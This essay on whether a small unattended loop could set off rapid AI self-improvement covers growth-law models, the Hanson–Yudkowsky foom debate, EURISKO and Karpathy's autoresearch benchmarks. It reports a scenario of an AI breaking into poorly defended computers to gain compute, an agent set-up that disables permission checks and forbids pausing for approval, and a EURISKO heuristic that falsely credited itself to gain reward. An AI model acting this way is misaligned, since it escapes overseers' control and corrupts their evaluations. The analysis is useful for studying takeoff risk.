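# The "AI foom in a basement" scenario: whether a small unattended loop could produce rapid AI self-improvement

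## What the scenario claims and how a loop could compound

The "AI foom in a basement" scenario is the claim that a small group, or a single machine left running, could start a very fast rise in AI capability with little computing power and outside the major AI laboratories. "Foom" is slang among AI safety researchers for a rise in which an AI system goes from unimpressive to far beyond human ability within days, weeks or a few months. "Basement" refers to who starts the rise and with what resources, so the same rise inside a company with a million chips would be a foom but not a basement one.

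The safety researcher Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, describes the classic version, which he associates above all with the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. A small team builds a system that repeatedly improves itself, on so little hardware that it amounts to a "brain in a box in a basement", and it becomes superintelligent in an unprepared world. Byrnes thinks something close to this is likely, although he doubts that it requires self-improvement. He also reports that most alignment researchers place the scenario between "extraordinarily unlikely" and "already falsified". Opponents hold that large gains in AI need frontier computing power, large amounts of data and scarce expertise, none of which a basement has. For years people argued the matter from first principles, most fully in a 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. Some programs now also run parts of the loop on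 hardware a private person can afford.

### Unattended loops and closed loops

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that uses them to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Training adjusts the weights to improve these predictions. Pre-training comes first and uses a huge body of general text. Post-training is usually smaller and shapes skills and behaviour, such as writing code or following instructions. Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with enough hardware can download these open-weight models, run them and train them further. Open-weight models are important to the basement scenario because someone else has already done and paid for the pre-training.

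Developers track pre-training with validation loss. They hold some text back from training, run the model over it and average how badly it predicted each token, so a lower loss is better. If the model gives the correct token a probability of one half every time, the loss is 1 bit per token; at one quarter it is 2 bits. A program can compute the loss without human judgement, which makes it a convenient target for automation. But it measures only text prediction, and a small model can get better at predicting web text while remaining useless at running experiments.

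A model only produces text, so to make it act, developers wrap it in a scaffold, which is the code, prompts and tools that pass its output to a computer, return the results and let it try again. A better scaffold gets more out of the same weights. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Anthropic informally estimated that scaffolds, prompting and other improvements made after pre-training were worth a threefold gain in efficiency each year. Better training algorithms gave roughly another threefold gain, while the computation used in the largest training runs grew about 4.5-fold a year. Algorithms and scaffolds are software, so a loop on a few machines could in principle find better ones, but it cannot increase its own supply of chips.

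An unattended loop is a program that proposes a change, tests it, keeps or drops it, and repeats, with no person involved. The research agent is the AI model that proposes and runs the experiments, together with its tools. The target model is the model that the experiments are meant to improve, and it is often much smaller.

Suppose someone pays for access to a leading commercial model and sets it to work overnight on the training code of a small language model. By morning, the agent has run a hundred experiments without human involvement and lowered the small model's validation loss. But the agent itself has not improved, and the next night it works on training code whose easy gains are gone. Gains can compound only in a closed loop, where the improved system carries out the next round of improvement, so that Monday's gain makes Tuesday's research better. In a partial case, an agent rewrites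 its own scaffold and uses the new code in the next round, but its weights stay the same.

The phrase "recursive self-improvement" blurs this difference. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, found that some writers use it for any case in which models' abilities feed back into model development. Others reserve it for improvement that needs no people, or for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Evidence of self-improvement in the loosest sense is easy to find, but it gives very little support to a foom.

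### What counts as low-resource

Most AI training runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once, and anyone with a credit card can rent them by the hour. In early December 2026, Runpod's *GPU Cloud Pricing* listed an RTX 4090, a gaming card, at $0.89 an hour and the newer RTX 5090 at $1.39. An H100, the Nvidia data-centre chip that the industry uses as a standard for comparison, cost $4.39 an hour. H100s linked into a cluster cost $4.79 each, and a customer could rent up to 64 of them with no commitment.

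At the other extreme is Colossus 2, one of the largest AI data centres, whose chips belong to SpaceXAI. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Colossus 2*, updated on November 27, 2026, that the site holds about 1,475,000 H100-equivalents. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* defines one H100-equivalent as the peak performance of one H100.

| Set-up | Rent per hour | Rent for 30 days | Size in H100s |
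|---|---|---|---|
| One gaming GPU (RTX 4090) | $0.89 | $641 | about 0.2, going by price |
| One data-centre GPU (H100) | $4.39 | $3,161 | 1 |
| One node of eight H100s | $35.12 | $25,286 | 8 |
| 32 H100s in a cluster | $153.28 | $110,362 | 32 |
| Colossus 2, at the cluster rate | about $7.1 million | about $5.1 billion | 1,475,000 |

The price of Colossus 2 is notional and serves only to compare its size with the other set-ups. The steps between the small set-ups are modest. An H100 costs about five times as much as the gaming card, a node is eight H100s, and the 32-chip cluster is four nodes. Colossus 2 is about 46,000 times the size of that cluster. Running at peak, the 32 H100s would need more than five years to do what Colossus 2 can do in an hour, and a single H100 would need about 168 years.

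The gap has also been widening. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts Colossus 2's power capacity at about 946 megawatts, while the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average.

So a student could afford to run a gaming card for a month, and a small start-up could afford to run 32 H100s for as long, though that is more hardware than "basement" suggests. These prices cover only the machines that run the experiments. If the research agent is a commercial model, it also depends on a very large training run that someone else paid for, and it runs on someone else's chips.

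### How growth compounds

Whether a closed loop speeds up or fades depends on two opposing effects. Better software does more research, but each discovery leaves fewer easy ones to find. The economist Charles Jones combined these effects in a growth law in 1995, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI.

Let A be the level of software, meaning how much a fixed amount of computation achieves. When A doubles, developers need half the computation for the same result. Let S be research effort. Then

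(dA/dt)/A = k · S^λ · A^(−β)

The left side is the proportional growth rate of A, and k sets the starting speed. The exponent λ accounts for researchers partly duplicating one another's work when they work at the same time. With λ = 0.8, doubling effort multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.8, or about 1.74, rather than 2. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Each doubling of A cuts the growth that a given effort yields by 29 percent if β = 0.5 and by 53 percent if β = 1.1.

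When people do the research, S depends on hiring. Cunningham and colleagues note that steady growth has required ever more research effort in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. If AI does all of the research on fixed hardware, S instead grows in proportion to A. When A doubles, each AI researcher needs half the computation, so the same chips can run twice as many and S doubles too. Replacing S with A turns the right side into k·A^(λ−β).

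Whether the loop accelerates depends on whether the returns to research, r = λ/β, are above 1. If they are, each doubling of A comes sooner than the last. At exactly 1 the doublings keep a constant pace, which is ordinary exponential growth. Below 1 each doubling takes longer than the one before. Cunningham and colleagues call the accelerating case "self-sustaining", meaning that AI progress speeds up while outside inputs such as human labour and chips stay fixed. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion, but he left out the condition on r. Under the growth law, even a fully automated research programme slows down if r is below 1.

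Assuming that S rises in step with A favors the scenario because it treats research as thinking alone. Research also needs computing power for experiments, which a fixed set of machines cannot expand.

In an example with λ = 0.8 and a first doubling that lasts 12 months, β determines whether a closed loop speeds up or slows down. If β = 0.5, each doubling takes 2^(−0.3), or 0.81, times as long as the one before it. If β = 1.1, the factor is 2^0.3, or 1.23. The bottom row of the table shows an unattended loop that is not closed, so S never changes.

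| Loop | r | First doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, β = 0.5 | 1.6 | 12 months | 1.8 months | 56 months |
| Closed, β = 0.8 | 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 120 months |
| Closed, β = 1.1 | 0.73 | 12 months | 78 months | 363 months |
| Unattended only, β = 0.5 | 1.6 | 12 months | 272 months | 898 months |

With β at 0.5, ten doublings take less than five years if the loop is closed and about 75 years if it is open. In the accelerating case, the infinitely many doublings after the tenth would together take only eight more months, so the equation reaches infinity at about month 64. No physical system can do that, so some limit outside the equation has to end the acceleration earlier. The slow and fast closed loops are hard to tell apart at first, because the second doubling takes about 15 months in the slow loop and 10 in the fast one, a difference that noisy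 measurements could easily hide.

None of these loops is a foom, since even the fastest takes almost five years. The first doubling alone takes a year, and no value of r can make the whole rise shorter than its first doubling. With β = 0.5, ten doublings take 4.7 times as long as the first, so to fit them into eight weeks, the first would have to take about 12 days. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is one doubling roughly every nine months, achieved by a whole industry while its workforce and hardware were growing. To finish in eight weeks, a basement loop would have to start out more than twenty times faster.

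The requirements are stricter with β = 1.1. Ten doublings in eight weeks would need a first doubling in under two days, and each later one would take longer than the last. Progress would be fastest on the first day and then slow down. A foom in weeks therefore requires both r above 1 and a very short first doubling.

The first doubling can be quick. Someone who starts with badly tuned code can double its efficiency in an afternoon by copying published methods. But other people worked out those methods, and a quick first doubling is little evidence of how long the next will take once few are left to copy.

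Ten doublings multiply A by 1,024, but how much that would improve a system is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, rise with computation. If better software counts the same as more computation, ten doublings would add about 45 points. By their figures, 16 points separate Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, from the later Claude Opus 4.8. Forty-five points would be a very large jump, but nobody knows where on the index "far beyond human ability" lies, or whether the relationship between computation and scores holds that far.

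The same paper roughly estimates the strength of the real feedback. Training efficiency and research inputs have both been growing about threefold a year, which puts r near 1, the dividing line. With r near 1, AI progress would sustain its own acceleration only if each extra point on the index raised research effort by at least 15 percent. Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely an overestimate. Spread over the 16 points, even that gain comes to only 9 percent a point. On these numbers, the feedback is real but too weak to sustain acceleration, though Cunningham and colleagues think it is strengthening. The estimate also describes a frontier lab, where research inputs include a growing supply of chips that a basement loop with the same r would lack.

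The exponents need not stay constant either. Suppose a training run has two stages that each use half of the computation, and the agent can improve only one of them. Even if it eliminates all the computation in that stage, the total falls by half and A doubles once. Progress may look explosive until then, but afterwards it stops. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt". They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, which are also the tasks that suit an unattended loop. Some targets also have a hard limit. For example, code that already uses a chip at half of its capacity can become at most twice as fast.

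### Three questions for each case

The loop may have improved the research agent, the scaffold around it, or a small target model that takes no part in the research. Lowering the validation loss of such a model can be a good result without changing S.

A small loop relies on work done by larger actors. The rent on a single H100 does not cover pre-training the model that chose the experiments, developing the published methods the loop tried, or training the open-weight model it started from. If most of the ability came from a frontier lab, the small hardware bill understates the resources involved. If the agent got better halfway through because its vendor released a new version, the vendor's computers produced that part of the gain.

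Estimating r requires a series of rounds, with the time or number of experiments each gain took, to show whether the gains sped up or slowed down. A single improvement, however impressive, gives a value only for the first doubling. If the loop was closed and equal proportional gains kept arriving sooner on the same hardware, r was above 1 over that stretch.

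## The original proposal of a program that rewrites itself

I. J. Good argued in 1965 that an intelligence explosion was possible, but he did not say who would build the first machine that can design better machines, or with what resources. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave an answer in his 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, a long exchange of blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and the transcript of a debate the two held in 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street.

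At Jane Street, Yudkowsky spoke of "a brain in a box in a basement", a phrase he said he had taken from someone else. In his scenario, a programming team much like the small, hopeful AI projects of the time finds a few deep insights, combines them with published work, and builds an AI in its basement that is smart enough to reprogram itself. In 2008 he expected the rise that followed to take weeks or hours. He also said that his core argument would still hold if the rise took two years, which is slower than most people mean by "foom". Hanson pointed out that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secret for two years is difficult but has been done before.

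### Yudkowsky's premises

The two men divided what makes a mind capable into architecture (its general design) and content (the knowledge and routines that fill it). Yudkowsky thought architecture mattered far more. Chimpanzees have almost the same brain areas as humans, and only about five million years of evolution separate the two species, yet no chimpanzee has become a scientist, even when raised among people. He also argued that the brain's design cannot contain very much information, because the whole human genome holds about 750 megabytes, most of it probably junk. In 2011 he guessed that about ten more insights, each on the scale of Judea Pearl's work on causality, would be enough to build a mind. He thought an AI with the right architecture could then collect its content from the internet.

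His next premise was that a program can improve the part of itself that does the improving. Suppose an AI stores and retrieves its memories with some method X, and someone asks it to invent a better one. This is an ordinary programming problem, except that the AI itself uses X. It can install the new method and use its improved memory to work on the next problem. People cannot do this. The invention of science changed what people knew and how they used their brains, but not their neural circuitry.

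Yudkowsky illustrated the difference with a bond. If the owner spends the interest every year, total returns grow in a straight line, y = m·t. If the owner reinvests it, growth depends on what has already accumulated, so dy/dt = m·y and y grows exponentially. Human knowledge had grown roughly exponentially while brains stayed the same. He therefore expected growth to be faster than exponential once the brains improved too, unless the process died out early.

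He described when it dies out using the number k, borrowed from nuclear physics, where k is the number of new neutrons each neutron releases. Here k is the amount of further improvement each improvement leads to. His example was a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, which makes itself 20 percent faster and uses the extra speed to look for more savings. Its total gain rises to 24 percent, then 24.8, and levels off at 25, because each step adds a fifth of the one before. The limit is 0.2/(1 − k), with k = 0.2. If k were 0.9, the same first step would bring the total gain toward 200 percent, and at k = 1 the gain would have no limit.

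Yudkowsky concluded that a self-improving AI "should either flatline or FOOM", since only a very exact law of diminishing returns would produce anything in between. That is too strong, because under the growth law in the previous section, a closed loop with r at 0.73 keeps improving, but each doubling takes somewhat longer than the last. Hanson objected to the mathematics because anyone can derive infinite growth by picking two things that speed each other up and leaving out everything else. In real economies, dozens of factors change together, with several such loops among them, yet growth has mostly been exponential.

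The last premise was that the hardware already existed. Yudkowsky suspected that a mind of roughly human ability could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps from 1996, though he called this a "very rough eyeball estimate, no real numbers behind it". His reasons were that evolution is a poor designer and that neurons fire at most a couple of hundred times a second, while a processor of the time ran two billion steps per second. A machine that thought as people do, but a million times faster, would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds.

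But he did not expect the AI to stay on its first machine. In one of his examples, an AI improves itself very slowly on a thousand processors, then breaks into poorly defended computers across the internet or rents a larger cluster. The extra computing power might lift k above 1. In his scenario, the basement is where the rise starts, so an experiment that confines a loop to one GPU leaves out a way of growing that he considered important.

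### Hanson's reply

Hanson agreed that machines would eventually do most of the world's thinking, and that the economy might then grow a hundred or a thousand times faster. He granted that Yudkowsky's scenario had some chance of happening, but he found it implausible that one small project could outgrow everyone else combined.

Hanson's main historical example was Douglas Engelbart, who led the team that showed the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to the public in 1968. Engelbart wanted to build tools that would help his team build better tools, and he understood earlier than almost anyone what those tools would look like. His team still displaced nobody, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson explained this by saying that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky replied that the example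 lacked the crucial feedback, because a mouse cannot design better mice, and that the outcome might have been different if each click had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point.

Hanson compared minds to cities. Few people would move to a better-planned New York built in the desert, because most of New York's value lies in the people and businesses already in it. He calculated that twenty insights, each doubling an AI's effectiveness, would multiply it by about a million, which he considered nowhere near enough. He estimated that an AI starting below the level of one person would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude, or over sixty doublings, in about a week to overtake the world. Yudkowsky called that an exaggeration. He allowed for some years of ordinary development, followed by a jump of two to six orders of magnitude to reach advanced nanotechnology. That is 7 to 20 doublings,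 a range that includes the ten worked through in the previous section, although he was talking about overall capability and the growth law measures software efficiency.

Much then depended on whether one project's improvements would spread to others. Yudkowsky thought they mostly would not. AI projects in 2008 used incompatible designs, and even two copies of one program that had learned about apples separately would store the idea in different forms. An AI could therefore rewrite its own code far more easily than it could sell the change to another AI. Hanson considered the variety a sign of an immature field. New technologies usually begin in many styles and converge on a few standards, after which developers can reuse one another's work. A developer who starts from scratch alone then has to out-invent all of them together. Hanson said in 2011 that lots of people would have similar machines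 in their basements, so the winner's machine would need some enormous advantage that the others lacked.

### EURISKO

Both men drew on EURISKO, an earlier attempt at something like Yudkowsky's loop. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, developed the program in the late 1970s and early 1980s. In 2008 Yudkowsky thought it might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built.

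Eurisko grew out of Lenat's earlier program AM, which explored mathematics with a large set of heuristics, or rules of thumb. Some suggested topics and experiments, and others judged whether a result was interesting. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown wrote that AM was limited because it could not discover powerful new heuristics for the new fields it opened up. Lenat responded by treating heuristics as another field to explore. Lenat (1983) proposed a general model of discovery in which a program finds new heuristics as well as new objects and operations.

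The hard part was getting one rule to edit another without breaking it. Lenat explained in *EURISKO* that AM had benefited from a lucky match between its subject and its programming language. It stored mathematical ideas as short pieces of LISP code, and small changes to that code often produced another sensible mathematical idea. Similar changes to a heuristic nearly always produced nonsense. He therefore designed a new language that split each concept or heuristic into many labelled fields, called slots, so that changing one slot usually produced something meaningful. The journalist George Johnson's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of Its Own* (Alicia Patterson Foundation, 1984) gives examples from a space-battle game. The concept "Energy Gun" had one slot that classed it as both an offensive and a defensive weapon, and another that pointed to information about its range.

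EURISKO worked by proposing something, testing it and recording which heuristics had contributed to good results, so that it would use those more. Any heuristic could operate on any other, including the ones that revised heuristics. For instance, the program began with a heuristic to investigate extreme cases and later arrived at one to investigate cases close to the extremes. Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons applied the same loop to hardware design in *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures*. EURISKO generated layouts for three-dimensional electronic devices and computed how each would behave. Three experiments yielded some novel designs and design rules.

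EURISKO's best-known success came in a tournament of the game Traveller, in which each player designs a fleet of starships on a budget of a trillion credits. It fought many simulated battles against itself, and its fleet won in 1981. Alex_Altair and Dixon-Luinenburg recount in a short history of the program that the organisers changed the rules a week before the next year's event. EURISKO used the heuristics it had already found to design a new fleet and won again. The organisers told Lenat that they would cancel the competition if he entered a third time, and he did not enter.

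Lenat supplied EURISKO's starting concepts and heuristics for each subject and stepped in to prune bad rules, so the program did not run unattended. He credited the first Traveller victory about 60 percent to himself and 40 percent to EURISKO. The program's scoring could also reward bad heuristics. One heuristic inserted its own name as the creator of other, useful heuristics, which made EURISKO use it more often although it had contributed nothing.

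So EURISKO's improved rules did carry out the next round of improvement, but with a person's help, and even then the gains stopped. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, recalled that AM had made super-intelligent machines seem within reach, but that no generation of automated super-mathematicians had followed. By then Haase had written his own version of EURISKO at MIT, called CYRANO.

Yudkowsky thought EURISKO stalled because it edited its rules almost blindly. It had no abstract understanding of which changes were worth trying, so it used up the few easy ones and each success led to too few others. In his terms, k was below 1. Lenat concluded instead that programs learn slowly because they know so little, which Hanson found plausible. Lenat turned to Cyc, a project where people entered common-sense facts by hand. Cyc never became the learner he hoped for, which is evidence against entering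 knowledge by hand but weaker evidence against his diagnosis, since language models later acquired broad abilities by training on a large share of everything people have written. Recent programs that edit their own code use such models to propose the changes, so they start with far more knowledge than EURISKO had.

### How the predictions fared

The two views implied different paths for AI development. If a few insights matter most and ordinary hardware is enough, the decisive project can be small, and the economy may show little sign of it beforehand. If ability comes from large amounts of content and computing power, AI should attract heavy investment, firms should sell it widely and copy one another, and its economic effects should build up over years.

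*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 retrospective, compares the two men's views with what happened in the 15 years after their debate. It awards each point to the man whose view would have made those events less surprising.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Will AI arrive before computer emulations of scanned brains? | Yes | Probably not | Yudkowsky, by a little |
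| Can AI systems easily reuse one another's learned content? | No | Yes, as designs converge | Hanson |
| Do one project's improvements help the others? | Rarely | Yes | Hanson |
| Do algorithms matter much more than computing power? | Yes | No | Hanson |
| Does the right architecture make human content unimportant? | Yes | No | Unclear |

Hanson's clearest point is about computing power. In 2011 he said that most AI successes come when hardware gets cheap enough to run old methods more vigorously. Modern deep learning is usually dated to 2012, when the image-recognition program AlexNet used GPUs to train a much larger neural network than had been practical before. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, the computation used in machine-learning training runs then doubled about every six months until 2020. If a 1996 desktop were enough, there would be little reason to build a data centre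 like Colossus 2. Yudkowsky has since suggested that researchers needed so much hardware because of their own limits, not because computer science requires it. He could be right, but the record doesn't support his estimate, and nobody has built a mind that runs on a desktop.

The retrospective's verdict on sharing is more open to dispute. It points out that most AI systems now use one basic design, the transformer, and that developers routinely adapt a trained network to new tasks. Commenters replied that two language models still cannot directly exchange what they have learned, and that developers mostly train new models from scratch. Both descriptions seem accurate. For the basement scenario, the important form of sharing is downloadable open-weight models. These give a small group a far better start than Yudkowsky imagined, but they give every rival the same start, which makes a large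 lead harder to gain.

On content, Yudkowsky has cited AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that reached superhuman strength at Go without studying any human games. Hanson answered that narrow tools had always been able to progress quickly without much content. Language models, which are far more general, depend heavily on human writing. One commenter gave both men clear credit, Yudkowsky for expecting very general architectures and taking short timelines seriously, and Hanson for his views on computing power, massive investment and large projects that sell their output to the world.

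The safety researcher Paul Christiano turned Hanson's view of early economic effects into a prediction, which the blogger Scott Alexander reports in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. World output now doubles about every 25 years. Christiano expects it to double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, so there would be a large boom before the most extreme growth began. He reasons that an AI that is mediocre at self-improvement will come before one that is great at it. Even so, he put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three. Yudkowsky replied that regulation can keep products such as self-driving cars off the market while the underlying AI keeps advancing. If so, the lack of a boom would be weak evidence that foom is far off.

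None of these results directly tests what a very capable AI could do with access to its own code, which is the case Yudkowsky said in 2021 he was confident about. He strongly predicted that an AI well above the level of John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the twentieth century, would improve itself to superintelligence. He thought a von Neumann who could think at high speed, read his own source code and test changes on copies of himself could very likely do the same. He was less and less sure about AIs below that level, but did not rule it out.

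A small loop with a weaker research agent can therefore fail without contradicting his strong prediction. But the prediction also requires someone to have built an AI better than the best human scientists before the foom begins. A basement group could start from such an AI if a larger developer released one. Otherwise it would need a far cheaper way to build one. The version of the scenario that Byrnes defends relies on a new kind of algorithm to make this possible.

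## Karpathy's autoresearch on a single GPU

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, released a short program that has a language model work overnight on the training code of a much smaller model. Karpathy (2026) introduced *autoresearch* with a mock history from a future in which swarms of agents do all AI research and the code has gone through more than 10,000 generations. VentureBeat counted over 8.6 million views of his post about it within two days.

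### One editable file and one score

Three files do most of the work. `prepare.py` downloads the training text and computes the score, and the agent may not change it. `train.py` contains the target model and its training procedure, and the agent may change anything in it. `program.md` is a set of plain-English instructions that a person writes. The user opens a coding agent such as Claude or Codex in the folder, turns off its permission checks and tells it to start. The agent then repeats these steps:

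1. It reads the training code and the results so far, and decides what to try.
2. It edits `train.py`, for example to add a layer or change the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights.
3. It runs the script, which trains the target model for five minutes and scores it on held-out text.
4. If the score beats the best so far, it keeps the edit and builds on it. Otherwise it restores the previous version.
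5. It starts the next experiment without asking. The instructions, as Verdent quotes them, forbid it to pause for approval because the human "might be asleep".

Each run takes five minutes whatever the agent has changed, so the agent can run about 12 experiments an hour and 100 a night. At $4.39 an hour for an H100, eight hours cost about $35, plus whatever the agent's vendor charges.

The score is validation bits per byte, which is the total validation loss in bits divided by the length of the text in bytes. Suppose a held-out text of 4,000 bytes splits into 1,000 tokens and the model's loss averages 4 bits per token. The total is 4,000 bits, or 1 bit per byte. A version of the model with longer tokens would have a higher loss per token, even if it predicted the text equally well. The number of bytes stays the same, so the agent can change the model's vocabulary and still get a fair comparison.

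The five-minute limit makes experiments comparable on one machine, but it favors models that learn the most in that time on that chip. A commenter on Hacker News pointed out that a change can speed up the first few minutes of training and still limit how good the model eventually gets. For weaker hardware such as laptops, Karpathy recommends training on simple, machine-written short stories and cutting the model from eight layers to about four. According to VentureBeat, one user who tried a Mac Mini said that 26 of 35 experiments had failed or crashed.

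### What the reported percentages measure

In one overnight run, Karpathy's agent did 126 experiments and lowered the score from 0.9979 to 0.9697, a drop of 2.8 percent. According to its report on GitHub, the agent began by applying changes from an earlier session, such as a smaller batch size and a ninth layer, so part of the drop came from known improvements. It then found new ones, mainly by adjusting the weights' starting values and weight decay, a penalty that keeps the weights small.

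The result that drew the most attention came from a two-day run on a 12-layer model. Hugging Face's *d12_optimized_286m_seed1* lists 286 million parameters for a model of this design and depth. The agent tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. At five minutes each, 700 experiments would take 58 hours on one GPU, which is more than two days, so either many stopped early or the run departed from the published set-up.

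Karpathy then applied all 20 changes to a 24-layer model. The time needed to match GPT-2 fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80, the reported 11 percent. These times are from the leaderboard for nanochat, Karpathy's project for training small language models cheaply, where the reference run uses eight GPUs. The leaderboard's baseline in late January was 3.04 hours, so the time had already fallen by a third before the agent's work. In terms of the growth law, the agent's changes raised software efficiency by a factor of 1.12, or about a sixth of a doubling, so ten doublings would take 60 gains of that size.

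Many of the 20 changes corrected oversights in a project that Karpathy had thought was already well tuned. Schmid's *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption* lists a missing multiplier that had left the model's attention too diffuse, or spread over too many earlier tokens. The agent also found several poorly chosen optimizer settings and one group of weights that lacked regularization, a standard protection against overfitting.

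Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, reported a 19 percent gain after 37 experiments. *'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) gives this figure next to Karpathy's 11 percent, but Lütke's figure measures quality and Karpathy's measures training time. Lütke told an agent to build a version of autoresearch for a model that expands search queries, and let it run for eight hours. According to Schmid, the resulting model had 0.8 billion parameters and scored 19 percent higher than the project's previous model, which had 1.6 billion. A smaller model with a better score is useful for a search tool. But nobody can convert the 19 percent into a gain in training efficiency without knowing how the score responds to more training, and the comparison is with only one project's earlier model.

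Lütke also used a variant of the loop on Liquid, Shopify's software for filling in web page templates. Willison (2026), in *Shopify/liquid*, reports that about 120 experiments made Liquid 53 percent faster. The run involved no model training, so it shows how widely the method applies but isn't evidence about AI improving AI.

A loop that keeps whatever scores better also keeps lucky results. Training starts from random weights determined by a number called the seed, and changing the seed shifts the score slightly. A commenter on Hacker News noticed that the last improvement the agent had kept on Karpathy's launch chart was a change of seed from 42 to 137. A comment on GitHub quotes Karpathy as later finding that this seed did not help in a new run and that another gain had not reproduced either. Someone else asked whether running so many experiments would end up fitting the changes to the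 held-out text. Such fitting would not easily explain the 11 percent improvement, since those changes also worked on a larger model and in a different test.

### Tuning settings or doing research

Hyperparameters are settings people choose before training, such as the number of layers or the learning rate. Software for choosing them automatically is much older than language-model agents, and critics said that Karpathy had reinvented it. He replied at the launch that an agent can rewrite any part of the code instead of working from a fixed list of settings, and that it learns from each result before choosing the next experiment. But he agreed that most of its changes seemed to be tuning. Models given open-ended problems struck him as "cagy" and "scared". He wrote in a Hacker News (2026) thread on March 20 that the agent currently defaults to "something resembling hyperparameter tuning" without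 more specific instructions, and that he had considered the name "autotune".

More specific instructions did change what the agent tried. For a second round, Karpathy told it to look for ideas in modded-nanoGPT, a project where people compete to train a small model quickly. The time to match GPT-2 fell further, from 1.80 hours to 1.65. Most of the agent's changes were still tuning, but some added new parts to the model's architecture, and some of those helped. An ordinary tuning program could not have written that code, but the ideas came from other people's work, which Karpathy had pointed the agent to.

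VentureBeat reports that, in a similar case, 35 agents on a network run by Hyperspace AI did 333 experiments on the night of March 8 and within 17 hours had rediscovered techniques that took human researchers years to establish. One was RMSNorm, which keeps the numbers inside a network at a stable scale. The language models behind such agents are trained on text that covers these techniques, so the result is weak evidence that the agents could have invented them.

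### Agents against standard optimizers

*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) tested the critics' claim in a controlled experiment. The researchers ran nine search methods on the autoresearch task, giving each 24 hours of training time on one GPU and repeating every run with three seeds. All the methods started from Karpathy's default settings, which scored about 0.991. A script extracted 14 hyperparameters from the training code, and the researchers set each one's range by hand.

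Four of the methods use no language model. TPE sorts past trials into good and bad, then proposes settings that are common among the good and rare among the bad. SMAC fits a statistical model to past trials and uses it to predict which settings will do well. CMA-ES draws settings from a normal distribution around its current best guess, then shifts and reshapes the distribution toward the settings that work. Random search picks settings at random.

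Four others rely on a language model. Two are versions of LLAMBO, in which the model predicts how candidate settings will score. The third is an agent that may change only the 14 settings, and the fourth is an agent that rewrites the training code, as in autoresearch. The ninth method, Centaur, is a hybrid. CMA-ES runs its search, but on 30 percent of trials a language model is given the cloud's centre, size and shape and may replace the proposed settings with its own.

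The table gives the best score of each run, averaged over the three seeds, and the standard deviation between seeds. The last column gives the share of trials that crashed because they ran out of memory on the chip. Qwen 0.8B and 27B are open-weight models with 0.8 and 27 billion parameters.

| Method | Best score | Standard deviation | Memory crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 | 0.0012 | 17% |
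| Hybrid, Qwen 27B | 0.9763 | 0.0005 | 15% |
| Hybrid, Qwen 0.8B | 0.9766 | 0.0008 | 13% |
| Hybrid, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9767 | 0.0013 | 20% |
| TPE | 0.9768 | 0.0019 | 11% |
| Code-editing agent, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 | 0.0027 | 5% |
| SMAC | 0.9778 | 0.0020 | 36% |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 | 0.0036 | 16% |
| Code-editing agent, Qwen 27B | 0.9814 | 0.0046 | 12% |
| Code-editing agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9826 | 0.0004 | 3% |
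| LLAMBO (as first published), Qwen 27B | 0.9862 | 0.0041 | 48% |
| Random search | 0.9873 | 0.0021 | 56% |
| LLAMBO (later software version), Qwen 27B | 0.9882 | 0.0012 | 61% |
| Agent limited to 14 settings, Qwen 27B | 0.9904 | 0.0002 | 1% |
| Code-editing agent, Qwen 0.8B | 0.9910 | 0.0001 | 19% |

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that editing code narrows the gap to the best standard optimizer without closing it, but their results look more like a tie. The scores of TPE and the code-editing agent with Opus 4.6 differ by 0.0002, and each method's scores varied about ten times as much between seeds. With three runs each, the standard error of the difference is about 0.0019.

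Even a tie weakens the view that the agent does something tuning cannot. The agent could rewrite everything, yet it did no better than a program that adjusts 14 numbers and has no built-in knowledge of neural networks. Random search achieved about a quarter of TPE's gain. The comparison also didn't count the time the language models spent thinking, which favored them.

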